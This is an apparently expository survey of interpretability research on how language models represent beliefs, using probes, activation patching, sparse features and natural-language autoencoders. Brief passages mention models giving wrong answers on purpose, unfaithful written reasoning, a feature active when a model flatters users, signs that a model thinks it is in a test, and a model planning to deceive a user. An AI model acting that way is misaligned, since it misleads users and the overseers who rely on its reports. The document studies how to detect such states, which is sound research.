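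The 2026 paper *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also separates order from names, using 3,000 prompts that each list nine objects in boxes. It isolates one subspace for order and another for names in the vectors that attention heads compare.

These results are consistent with the account of CausalToM, where the answer "beer" showed that the model used order rather than names, but a model would probably rely more on names in a story with 20 characters. The drink is the last item in its sentence in CausalToM, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models supplement position mainly with the lexical mechanism for items in that place. A model that relied too much on position might attribute to Bob the beliefs of a character mentioned just before or after him.

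CausalToM's fixed wording is another limitation. Each character appears once in the story and does one thing, whereas characters in real narratives reappear in varying order. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the groups, their formula still worked well at first. But at about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and positional information for most of the first half of the list had nearly disappeared.

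### A belief, or a record of who did what?

At the word "beer", the model stores "first character, first object, first state". This triple records only what happens in the story, where Bob fills the bottle with beer. The model could use the same triple to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", which is not a question about belief. Prakash and colleagues ask only about beliefs, so their experiments don't show whether the model would answer the two kinds of question differently.

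The prompt also specifies that characters form a belief only when they do something themselves or can observe it, and that the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. With these rules, a model can turn a record of actions into answers about beliefs without having learned how people come to believe things.

No one in the CausalToM stories has a false belief. Each container receives one drink, which stays there, so the right answer is always either what the container really holds or "unknown". A model could answer every question from its record of reality, as long as it checked whether the character had filled the container or seen it being filled. The dataset therefore tests whether a model can track what people are unaware of, but not whether it can keep a false belief separate from the facts. BigToM contains false beliefs, but the evidence for lookbacks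 there is only preliminary.

Stories in which Bob watches Carla act are closer to tests of belief, because the model must attribute to him information about something he didn't do. The triple is still best described as a record of who acted on what. The model can combine this record with the rules in the prompt and the visibility sentence to work out who has information about which container.

The triple has no part for the attitude. A model might represent an attitude as a kind of relation, and there is some evidence that models mark relations. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which each person has several attributes. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. An ordering ID for the person isn't enough to identify a city here, because "second person"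 fits both Austin and Berlin.

In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activation at each city contained two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. Plotting these numbers against each other produced a grid with a separate cell for each combination. The experimenters asked the model to continue a pattern: if Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose? The answer is Berlin. When they changed the relation number at "Perm" in the question, the model's preference shifted towards the city in the next relation to Jose. Changing activations along random directions had little effect.

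The relation number partly reflects what a relation means, as well as the order of mention. The grid remained largely intact when Dai and colleagues rearranged the later sentences but kept the order in which the text first introduced the relations. In another text, Bob works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student, so two of the four relations are attitudes. Within the subspace that contains the grid, the activations for the two roles he dislikes resembled each other and differed from those for the other two. When the researchers varied how many of the four relations were similar in meaning, the pattern of resemblance changed accordingly.

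None of this shows that a model has a cell for "believes". The texts about Bob's jobs contain no beliefs, and CausalToM doesn't test this because all its questions use the same verb. An experimenter could combine the two designs in a story where Anna believes the cup is blue and wants it to be red, while Ben believes it is red and wants it to be blue. The experimenter would use stories about other people to estimate a vector for the difference between "believes" and "wants", then add it to the model's activations during a question about what Anna believes. If the model has a separate, reusable part for the attitude, its answer should change from "blue" to "red", and the same vector should change its answer about Ben from "red" to "blue".

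## How a language model keeps belief apart from reality

The stories about Bob's bottle and Carla's cup contain no false beliefs. To find out how a model keeps a false belief separate from the facts, Steele and colleagues used texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red."

Steele and colleagues' explanation has two parts. The *value slot* holds an attributed value, such as "blue". The *router*, at the last token of the question, selects whether the model reports Anna's belief or reality. Both are small subspaces rather than separate components of the network. They had eight dimensions in the main experiments and were found with distributed alignment search. The researchers used Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, because models with 3 billion often gave wrong answers.

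### Stated and inferred beliefs

A text can state what someone believes, or it can leave the model to infer the belief from what the person saw, as when Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red. Steele and colleagues call stated beliefs *asserted* and inferred beliefs *derived*.

Researchers trained one subspace to change answers about asserted beliefs and another to change answers about derived beliefs, then tested each on stories with the other kind of belief. In base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, transfer scores were between 0.74 and 0.97, where 1 means the subspace worked as well as it did on the kind of belief it was trained on.

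The two subspaces overlap only partly. About three of their eight dimensions correspond, with cosines of only 0.53 to 0.59, where 1 would mean identical directions. Steele and colleagues think this shared core explains the transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions, the transfer was 0.89 from derived to asserted beliefs but only 0.47 in the other direction. They suggest that tuning adds something specific to derived beliefs. Tuning can't always have this effect, because the tuned OLMo-2 model showed almost no asymmetry.

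Another experiment changed the text instead of the activations. If Carol sees Ben instead of Anna, she should think the cup is red. The model's answer changed accordingly in 99% of 200 stories for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw whom left the answer unchanged in all cases for both Qwen models and in 95% for Mistral.

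Steele and colleagues conclude that the value of an asserted belief reaches the slot directly from the text, while the value of a derived belief reaches it through the visibility lookback. The experiment shows that the answer depends on what Carol saw, but it changed only the text, so it can't show that a lookback links the two.

A text can also state a belief and then give the person a reason to change it. Steele and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model whose activations are not public, on 80 such stories. The model reported the new colour in 91% of cases when the person saw someone repaint the object, and kept the stated colour in 84% when the person didn't see it. When the text repeated the original belief after the repainting, the model always reported the stated colour. So the model didn't always repeat the last colour mentioned, nor did it always base its answer on what the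 person saw rather than what the text said.

### The same format for believed and real colours

The slot might still be used only for beliefs. Steele and colleagues tested this with texts that contain both a believed and a real colour. They trained a subspace to change the answer about Anna's belief and tested whether it also changed the answer about reality, then did the reverse. The transfer was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. With texts about materials instead of colours, it was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-14B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the result held in five layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network.

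These eight dimensions are not specific to belief, because they also affect answers about reality. The model could still keep the two colours in separate places. The text has a separate colour word in each clause, and the model could represent "blue" at one and "red" at the other in the same format.

This finding is modest on its own, because any model that reads the word "blue" has to represent that colour somehow, and a subspace that only recorded the colour word would pass the same test.

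The slot may also control what the model reports without controlling what it infers. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), gave models the rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace trained to change the reported colour always did so but never changed who received the object. Another subspace always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace for the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

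These texts contained no beliefs. But if beliefs work the same way, an intervention that makes the model output that Anna thinks the cup is red might not change its prediction of what she will do. Researchers could test this by swapping the colour and then asking the model which cup Anna will pick up.

The word "slot" also suggests more permanence than the evidence supports. When a text described the colours of two objects, probes at a later mention of one object decoded that object's colours only 7 to 9 percentage points better than the other's. After about 16 sentences of filler, the difference had nearly vanished. The model seems to retrieve a colour from the original clause when needed, as in the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues describe.

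### The router

If the slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality, something else must. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the question. The following example has the same design as their experiment:

- Original: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. The cup is". The model normally answers "red".
- Donor: "Ben believes the bowl is green."

The experimenter copies a small part of the donor's activation into the last token of the original. The donor has a different colour, so the answer reveals what the copied part contains:

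| Content of the copied part | Answer |
|---|---|
| The donor's colour | Green |
| A signal to report the belief | Blue |
| Nothing relevant | Red |

The models always gave the equivalent of "blue", not the donor's colour. Copying from a statement about reality had the opposite effect, making the models answer a question about Anna's belief with the real colour. These results held in all three model families, with 90 test items for each model.

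The routers for belief and reality seem to be separate, rather than two settings of a single switch. When Steele and colleagues used one router for the other's task, it achieved at most 28% of the effect, below the 30% limit they had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. The two subspaces were also nearly perpendicular.

They then used projection ablation to test whether the models need the routers in ordinary runs. The table shows accuracy before and after they removed the router that matched the question:

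| Model | Questions about belief | Questions about reality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

The models tended to give the other colour in the text instead, so they could still name colours. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace made little difference. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on texts with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't depend on one verb.

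If the router is just a signal to report the belief, adding it to a question that already asks about the belief should change nothing. This control failed in the Qwen models, where adding the router partly disrupted the answer. In Mistral, the test was uninformative because the original answer survived in 67% of cases with the router and 63% with a random subspace. Steele and colleagues attribute the disruption to donor activations that differ slightly from those that normally occur at such questions. The copied part may therefore contain more than a choice between belief and reality. Removing a router involves no copying, so that experiment avoids this problem.

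The evidence also comes from only one research group, a few sentence templates and answers that are nearly always colours. Qwen2.5-7B's answers to both questions were accurate enough for the slot experiment on only one of five samples of texts, compared with all five for the 14-billion-parameter model.

Each text also has only one believer, so the router experiments show how a model might choose between belief and reality, but not between Anna's belief and Ben's. To choose between two people's beliefs, the model would need something like the characters' ordering IDs. Steele and colleagues suggest that the router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they have not tested whether attention uses it that way.

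### Why a perfect probe doesn't settle the matter

The probe that Steele and colleagues trained at the colour words was perfectly accurate. That result does not necessarily contradict this account, because the probe read the whole activation, and the slot is only a tiny part of it.

The information the probe uses is also easy for the model to supply, because attention can copy "Anna believes" or "in reality" from the start of the clause to the colour word in the earliest layers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe succeeded from layer 1 onwards.

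The model does use the information, because the router can select the believed colour only if something in the text's activations marks which colour that is. The mark could be at the colour word, outside the slot, or at another token, such as Anna's name.

An experimenter could test whether the model uses the marks that the probe reads by exchanging only those marks and leaving both colours in place, much as Feng and Steinhardt exchanged binding IDs. If the answers about Anna and reality then swapped, the model would be using the marks. If the answers stayed the same, the probe would have found information that plays no part in them, or that the model also stores elsewhere. Steele and colleagues did not try this exchange.

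### Attention heads for belief and reality

Another group, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), found related evidence in attention heads. Their paper, *Mechanist*, presents a system of AI agents that plans and runs experiments on the inner workings of other models. The agents studied statements that conflict with facts a model could have learned in training. For example, a model might read that James believes hydrogen has atomic number 3, and then be asked either what he thinks or what the number really is.

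In Pythia-1B, switching off one head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on questions about the belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about reality fell only from 78% to 71%. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the reality questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%. Switching off random heads had little effect. The agents found similar divisions in OLMo and Qwen2.5 models, although answers about reality often depended on more heads in the larger models.

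This fits the idea that belief and reality have separate routers, but it also has a simpler explanation. The text about James contains only one possible answer, "3", so a model can answer correctly about his belief by repeating it. The head in layer 4 may just help with this repetition, and the other three may prevent it when the question is about reality. Steele and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by mentioning two colours. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether the heads they found read or write anything like a slot or a router, so their study is not a replication.

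### Fiction, hypotheticals and time

Belief is one of many contexts in which a cup can have a colour other than its real one. It may be green in a painting or a dream, or it may have been green last year. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that language handles all of these the same way, by opening a "mental space" and attaching descriptions to the things in it. Formal theories of meaning usually treat these contexts separately, because different inferences are valid in each.

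In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues tested whether models treat them alike. For instance, they trained a subspace to control which colour a model gives for a hypothetical situation ("If things were different, the cup would be green"). They then used it unchanged on beliefs, paintings and the past, and scored the transfer on the same scale from 0 to 1. They had decided beforehand that a score of 0.7 or more would count as a shared mechanism. All three models reached this on average, but two fell slightly below it in some runs:

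| Model | Average transfer | Range over three runs | Layer of the exchange | Layers where heads write the colour to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 | 19 of 32 | 16–20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 | 34 of 36 | 31–33 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 | 13 of 22 | 19–21 |

A subspace trained on the past also changed the answer for the future in 81% to 90% of cases, compared with 27% to 33% for random subspaces.

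The last two columns of the table give reason for some caution. In Qwen, the exchange took place after the heads had written the colours to the output. At that point, a subspace that only determines which colour the model is about to say could look like a shared router. Steele and colleagues tested for this with a donor that had a different colour, as in the example with Ben's bowl, and the model mostly gave a colour from its own text. However, they report this control only for paintings. In Falcon3, the exchange came well before the colour reached the output, so its result is better evidence of a shared router, but it is also the lowest of the three.

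### Believing, or just "not actual"?

If the same subspace selects beliefs, paintings and hypothetical situations, it may represent only that a description doesn't apply to the actual situation. A model with this signal could answer questions about Anna without representing that she *believes* anything.

The texts about Anna can't exclude this because her belief is always false, so "report what she believes" and "report the colour that isn't real" lead to the same answer. A text with three colours would separate them, such as one where Anna believes the cup is blue, a painting shows it as green, and it is really red. If a router trained on beliefs selected blue and one trained on paintings selected green, the model would have more than a general signal for "not actual". Steele and colleagues say they don't know whether the routers for two such contexts are separate.

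Some of their other results suggest that models do make finer distinctions. Probes that identify the type of context transferred between similar types, such as belief and reported speech, with 89% to 92% accuracy, but accuracy was only 53% to 76% between less similar types. Belief was no further from hypothetical situations than from the other types.

Steele and colleagues take this as support for Fauconnier, because theories that stress the opacity of belief reports suggest a sharper boundary. But none of their texts describes the same object in two ways, so they never tested opacity itself. A model could handle opacity correctly or incorrectly whether or not it has a special marker for belief.

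They also studied texts about what someone *used to* believe. A router for past beliefs and one for present beliefs each changed only answers about its own kind of belief, while a subspace for the believed colour worked for both. Neither colour has to be real, so a general signal for "not actual" couldn't distinguish them. The models did much worse with "might believe". When a text said that someone might believe the cup is blue but in fact believes it is red, the models gave the merely possible colour, blue, a probability of only 4% to 62%.

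The search for a router picks out whatever makes the difference between two answers. In the result about past beliefs, both answers concern beliefs, so the search may find only the difference between past and present and miss anything the two answers share. The result therefore doesn't reveal a reusable part that means "believe".

Neither paper compares believing with wanting, doubting or knowing. Even the verbs in the paraphrase test ("reckons" and "is convinced") express belief. *CoSToM* (2026), which traces beliefs, desires and intentions in language models, inserts activations from a dialogue into a second copy of the model and asks that copy about a character's mental state. A correct answer can show that the activations contain enough information to answer the question. But the second copy might infer a desire from information about the dialogue in the activations, so a correct answer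 would not show that the first copy had already represented that desire.

Tests of answers alone show that language models can fail to keep a user's attitude separate from the facts, and that the failure depends on the verb used to express the attitude. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) describes how 10 models responded when a user stated an attitude and then asked them to confirm it. The correct answer did not depend on whether the statement's content was true. But with some verbs, accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true content, while with others it was up to 14 points higher for false content. The advantage for true content disappeared or reversed with expressions such as "don't believe" and "seriously doubt".

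Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, also found that the verb "thinks" biased both models and people in false-belief tasks towards the place where the object used to be. One explanation is that "John thinks it is in the box" hints that it isn't. "Knows" doesn't hint at this, because people can only know what is true. A model whose router meant "not actual" might show the same bias, so experiments on the router need stories in which the belief is true.

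### Beliefs about beliefs

Steele and colleagues also studied nested beliefs. In one story, Ben thinks the cup is blue, but Anna knows it is red. The model should complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" with "blue". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on ordinary beliefs controlled these answers with a transfer of 0.90. Transfer in the other direction, from nested to ordinary beliefs, was 1.00. They conclude that nested beliefs reuse the value slot.

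But "blue" is also what Ben himself thinks, so a model that ignored the words "Anna thinks" would still answer correctly. The transfer would then be high just because the model treated both questions as the same.

Their experiment on the router avoids this problem. It used stories with three colours, in which one person is wrong about what another believes. Only the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, with some worked examples in the prompt, answered accurately enough. The router for nested beliefs had no effect on answers about ordinary beliefs, the router for ordinary beliefs had no effect on answers about nested ones, and neither brought in the donor's colour. So the evidence that nested beliefs reuse the slot comes from a different model than the evidence that they have a new router.

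The companion paper reports the same pattern in three model families for a painting inside a belief. The slot transferred almost completely (0.97), while the routers barely transferred (at most 0.02). This makes it less likely that the result for nested beliefs is peculiar to one model. But if every kind of nesting requires its own router, it is unclear how a model would handle a combination that was absent from its training data.

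*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that questions about deeply nested beliefs are often easier than they look. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" mentions four beliefs, but if all four people watched the cake's last move together, that one event is enough to answer it. In Hi-ToM, an earlier test, only 2.5% of the questions with four beliefs depended on four different events.

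They therefore wrote stories in which each additional belief depends on a different event. Four leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on questions about a single belief but only 20.0% on questions with four. When the models reasoned at length before answering, their average for four beliefs rose to 60.5%. Twenty human participants, who could not reread the stories, answered only 6.7% of the four-belief questions correctly. Low scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that a system lacks any representation of belief.

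You and colleagues examined two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, answering without extended reasoning. When the models got questions with four nested beliefs wrong, they often answered a shorter version of the question, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. These answers made up 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's.

To find out which part of the story an answer came from, You and colleagues prevented the question and answer tokens from attending to one paragraph at a time. For correct answers, hiding the paragraph with the decisive event divided the answer's probability by more than 100,000 on average, while hiding a paragraph that mattered only to a shorter version of the question reduced it by less than half. When the model had answered a shorter version by mistake, hiding the paragraph for that version had the largest effect in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen,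 and hiding the paragraph the model should have used made almost no difference.

They also copied activations between questions that differed in one name, where each question asked about three nested beliefs. Information about the changed person went directly from the name to the last token, without passing through the other names, and did so at similar layers for all three positions in the question. If the model followed a chain of pointers from one person to the next, we might expect the information to travel in steps.

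You and colleagues caution that the model could still form nested representations along the way. Collecting the names at the last token would not be enough either, because the model also needs their order.

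## Whole propositions and the network's own beliefs

The experiments on value slots and routers look for propositions that the researchers chose in advance. They can show how a model represents Anna's belief about a cup, but they can't reveal a belief or goal that nobody thought to test for. Finding those would require a method for reading whole propositions from the activations, along with the network's attitude to each.

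### Thought logging

Chalmers calls this aim "thought logging". A thought logger would take a full description of a network's computations and list the network's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning the game, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win it, and then the goal of making that move.

A list of active concepts would be much less useful, as the example of "kill" and "humans" showed. In a network that screens loan applications, the concepts of a loan, a refusal and an ethnic group might be active because the network represents that banks often refuse loans to this group, because it has the goal of refusing the group loans, or because it is supposing a refusal in order to work out what would follow.

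After the network reads "Anna believes the cup is blue", the log should contain the judgment that Anna believes the cup is blue. If it contained the judgment that the cup is blue, Anna's belief would appear to be the network's own.

Chalmers takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from a complete physical description of him. Nobody has such a description of a person, but researchers can record nearly everything a neural network computes. Chalmers still expects the work to take decades.

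One obstacle is that a complete log might never end. Anyone who believes that the cup is blue is arguably also disposed to believe that the cup is blue or it is raining, that the cup is blue or it is snowing, and so on. A practical log would have to include only the currently active attitudes, or only the most important ones.

There is also no complete theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. On some theories, it depends on what the state correlates with, and on others, on what the state leads the system to do. Probes provide evidence about a state's correlations, and interventions provide evidence about its effects. According to Chalmers, most people think neither correlations nor effects are enough alone. What a state represents may also depend on the network's surroundings. On a popular view in philosophy, which liquid the word "water" refers to depends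 on which liquid is in the speaker's environment, so the activations alone would not determine what the word refers to. Chalmers suggests that a log could often avoid this problem by using a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

Existing methods have more practical shortcomings. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the researchers had changed something narrower than the proposition. They also had to choose the proposition beforehand. Models that write out their reasoning provide ready-made sentences, some of them about goals and probabilities, but this reasoning leaves out a lot and sometimes gives false reasons for the model's answer.

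### What sparse features leave out

Sparse autoencoders are better suited to an open-ended log because they find features that nobody specified. Chalmers discusses a 2024 analysis of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, by Adly Templeton and colleagues. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. One feature responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that feature, the model talked about the bridge constantly.

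The dictionary was large but incomplete. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs appeared to have their own features. Slightly under half of the features seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. The Golden Gate feature also responded to other bridges.

A log of these features would still not show who believes what, because it could be the same if Anna and Ben swapped beliefs.

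Chalmers allows that some features might represent whole propositions. For instance, one feature responds to unsafe code and might mean "this code is unsafe". But there can't be a feature for every proposition, because the earlier example of nested beliefs alone has a billion combinations, about 30 times the number of features in the largest autoencoder.

It is also hard to tell whether a feature represents an attitude. For example, another feature is active when the model flatters the user. The model might have the goal of flattering, or it might represent the concept of flattery, or it might do neither, since a person can flatter without thinking about flattery. Chalmers suggests combining features for concepts with some method for detecting which of them belong together.

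### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a method for decoding a small set of facts from a model's activations. Given the activations for "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", it should output LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). They used Tulu-2-13b, which has 40 layers and 5,120 dimensions. Each text gave the country, job and favourite food of two people, so the method had six propositions to decode.

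The first step is to find the names and attributes. Feng and colleagues trained one probe each for names, countries, jobs and foods. To get the direction for "Laos", they averaged the activations that represent Laos and subtracted the average over all countries. At each token, the probe outputs the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or nothing if every dot product is below a threshold.

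The second step is to match them. As in the earlier work on binding IDs, the method assumes that the model adds matching tags to "Alice" and "Laos". The experimenters needed to find the subspace that contains these tags, and did so as follows:

1. They moved the tags on the two names to the midpoint between them, and did the same for the countries. The model could then no longer tell who lived where, and guessed.
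2. They added a small vector x to the activation at "Alice" and subtracted it at "Bob". They also added a vector y at "Laos" and subtracted it at "Peru".
3. They measured F(x, y), the average probability of the correct country when they asked where each person lives. If x and y fit together as tags, this should rise above 0.5.
4. They calculated how the effect of x depends on y, using the second derivative H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF. This is a matrix that shows which directions at a name fit which directions at a country.

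The 50 most important directions in H form the binding subspace. The experimenters project two activations onto it and take a weighted dot product to measure how well the activations' tags match.

In the last step, the method assigns each attribute to the name with the highest matching score. For example, if "Laos" scores 300 with "Alice" and −200 with "Bob", the output is LivesIn(Alice, Laos). The type of attribute determines the relation, because in these texts a country is always where someone lives.

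Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model direct questions about each text. "All correct" in the table means the method found all six propositions and no others. The overlap score is the number of correct propositions the method found, divided by the number of distinct propositions that were either correct or found. If the method finds five of the six correct propositions and one wrong one, the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

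| Text | Questions: all correct | Probes: all correct | Questions: overlap | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
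| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The method needed the binding subspace. With a random subspace of the same size, it never got all six propositions right on any of the three kinds of text. Its overlap was about 0.3, roughly what we would expect if it recognised every attribute but assigned half of them to the wrong person (3/9 = 0.33). A 50-dimensional subspace from distributed alignment search did hardly better, although exchanging such subspaces had swapped two people's countries. So a subspace can work for an exchange without providing a usable measure of which attribute belongs to which person.

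The method is also less reliable when a text describes more people. In a text about three people, the matching scores did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third.

### When the probes and the answers disagree

In the lower half of the table, the model's answers are mostly wrong, but the probes still recover most of the facts. In three rows, the text began with "Always answer the opposite." In the last row, the experimenters had trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts.

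A third test concerned gender bias. The text might say that a nurse is male and a CEO is female, and the model was asked the CEO's gender. Both the model's answers and the probes were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, but the probes were much less biased. Feng and colleagues infer that bias affects the model twice, when it links people to attributes and when it answers. A later method that reads binding from the grid of person and relation numbers did better in the same test. Dai and colleagues report that it identified the right person in 95% of texts that fit the stereotype and 94% of those that contradict it.

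Feng and colleagues describe the decoded propositions as the model's beliefs about the text, which can be correct even when its answers are wrong. The tests with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" fit this description, since a model has to represent the right answer to reliably give the opposite one. But the propositions are only what the narrator states, and the model may or may not treat them as true.

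The method also cannot decode attitudes. Because it infers the relation from the type of attribute, it might output LivesIn(Alice, Laos) for "Alice lives in Laos", "Alice has never lived in Laos" and "Bob thinks Alice lives in Laos". Feng and colleagues studied three relations, none of which is a belief. To decode Bob's belief correctly, the method would need another probe for the attitude and a way to match at least three parts: Bob, believing and the proposition about Alice.

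### Descriptions in free text

Instead of assembling propositions from parts, researchers can train a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of:

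‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructed activation. The final versions recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, this formula doesn't require the text to be readable or to relate to what the activation means. They keep the text readable by first training the verbaliser on summaries of texts, then penalising it for drifting too far from its starting point.

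The descriptions sometimes include invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these details usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check them in other ways.

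One check is to change the input. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then found the likely source in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not.

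Another check is to edit the description. When the model was about to rhyme with "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two reconstructions as a steering vector, which made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

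The most important mistakes about beliefs would be mistakes about who holds them, and these may barely lower the reconstruction score. Suppose that which of two people holds which belief accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations. A description that leaves out this pairing would lower the score by one percentage point. One that reverses it would lower the score by only four points, because the error is twice as large and the formula squares it. A better test would be to swap Anna's and Ben's beliefs in the text and see whether the description changes to match.

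### Lists of words and the question of who did what

A simpler method lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and average this effect over a thousand texts to get a matrix J. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix the model normally uses to predict the next word, gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary.

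Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves what the activation generally makes the model more likely to talk about. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model uses these representations for reasoning as well as for speech. They compare the representations to a "global workspace", which in one neuroscientific theory makes a small amount of information available to many brain processes at once.

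In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also returns a list, not a sentence. If the list contains "fake", the model may have concluded that it is in a test, but the word alone doesn't show what is supposed to be fake or who thinks so. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, point out that a model planning to deceive the user involves the same concepts as a user planning to deceive the model.

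To find out whether the lens preserves such differences, they used sentences about pairs of people, such as a doctor who treats a nurse or the reverse. They varied the grammar so that word order did not reveal who did what. They then split the activation at the end of each sentence into the part the lens captures, built from the directions of up to 16 words, and the remainder. The table shows how often a linear probe identified a person's role correctly, where 50% is chance:

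| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the lens's part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| The lens's part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Nearly all the readable information about roles is therefore outside the part that the lens captures. However, the probes' high scores may depend partly on patterns specific to each pair of people, rather than on a general marker for "the one who acts". The probes in the table had seen the same pair in training. When Dawlah and colleagues trained them on two pairs and tested them on a third, accuracy for the whole activation fell to 28%. That is worse than guessing, which they attribute to the way they set up the probing. At the person's own token, accuracy was 59–64%.

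The lens's part also contributed to the answers in Gemma-3-27B-IT. Removing its ten most active directions at a person's token reduced accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on another question about the same people stayed at 92%. Removing a random subspace had little effect. In Qwen3.6-27B, removing the lens's directions made hardly any difference. A word list could thus miss a distinction that the model represents, even if the directions behind the list help the model make it.

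### From truth directions to beliefs

A log of a network's own beliefs would have to separate what the network treats as true from what it only represents. Researchers have looked for a "truth direction" along which the network's activations differ between true and false statements.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find one without telling the probe which statements are true. They presented each statement twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises:

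(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from answering 50% to everything.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that many properties other than truth also meet these conditions. Suppose the text reports Anna's opinion on every statement. A probe that outputs 1 for the answer Anna would give and 0 for the other has a perfect score, even if Anna is always wrong. Researchers using this probe would mistake a belief the model attributes to Anna for the model's own.

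Their other objection came from experiments in which probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. This can happen if, for example, a probe reads t + 2tn, where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The probe's output is then 3t for ordinary statements, which always has the right sign, and −t for negated statements, which always has the wrong sign. Training on both kinds of statement removes the ambiguity, because t and tn are equal only for ordinary statements.

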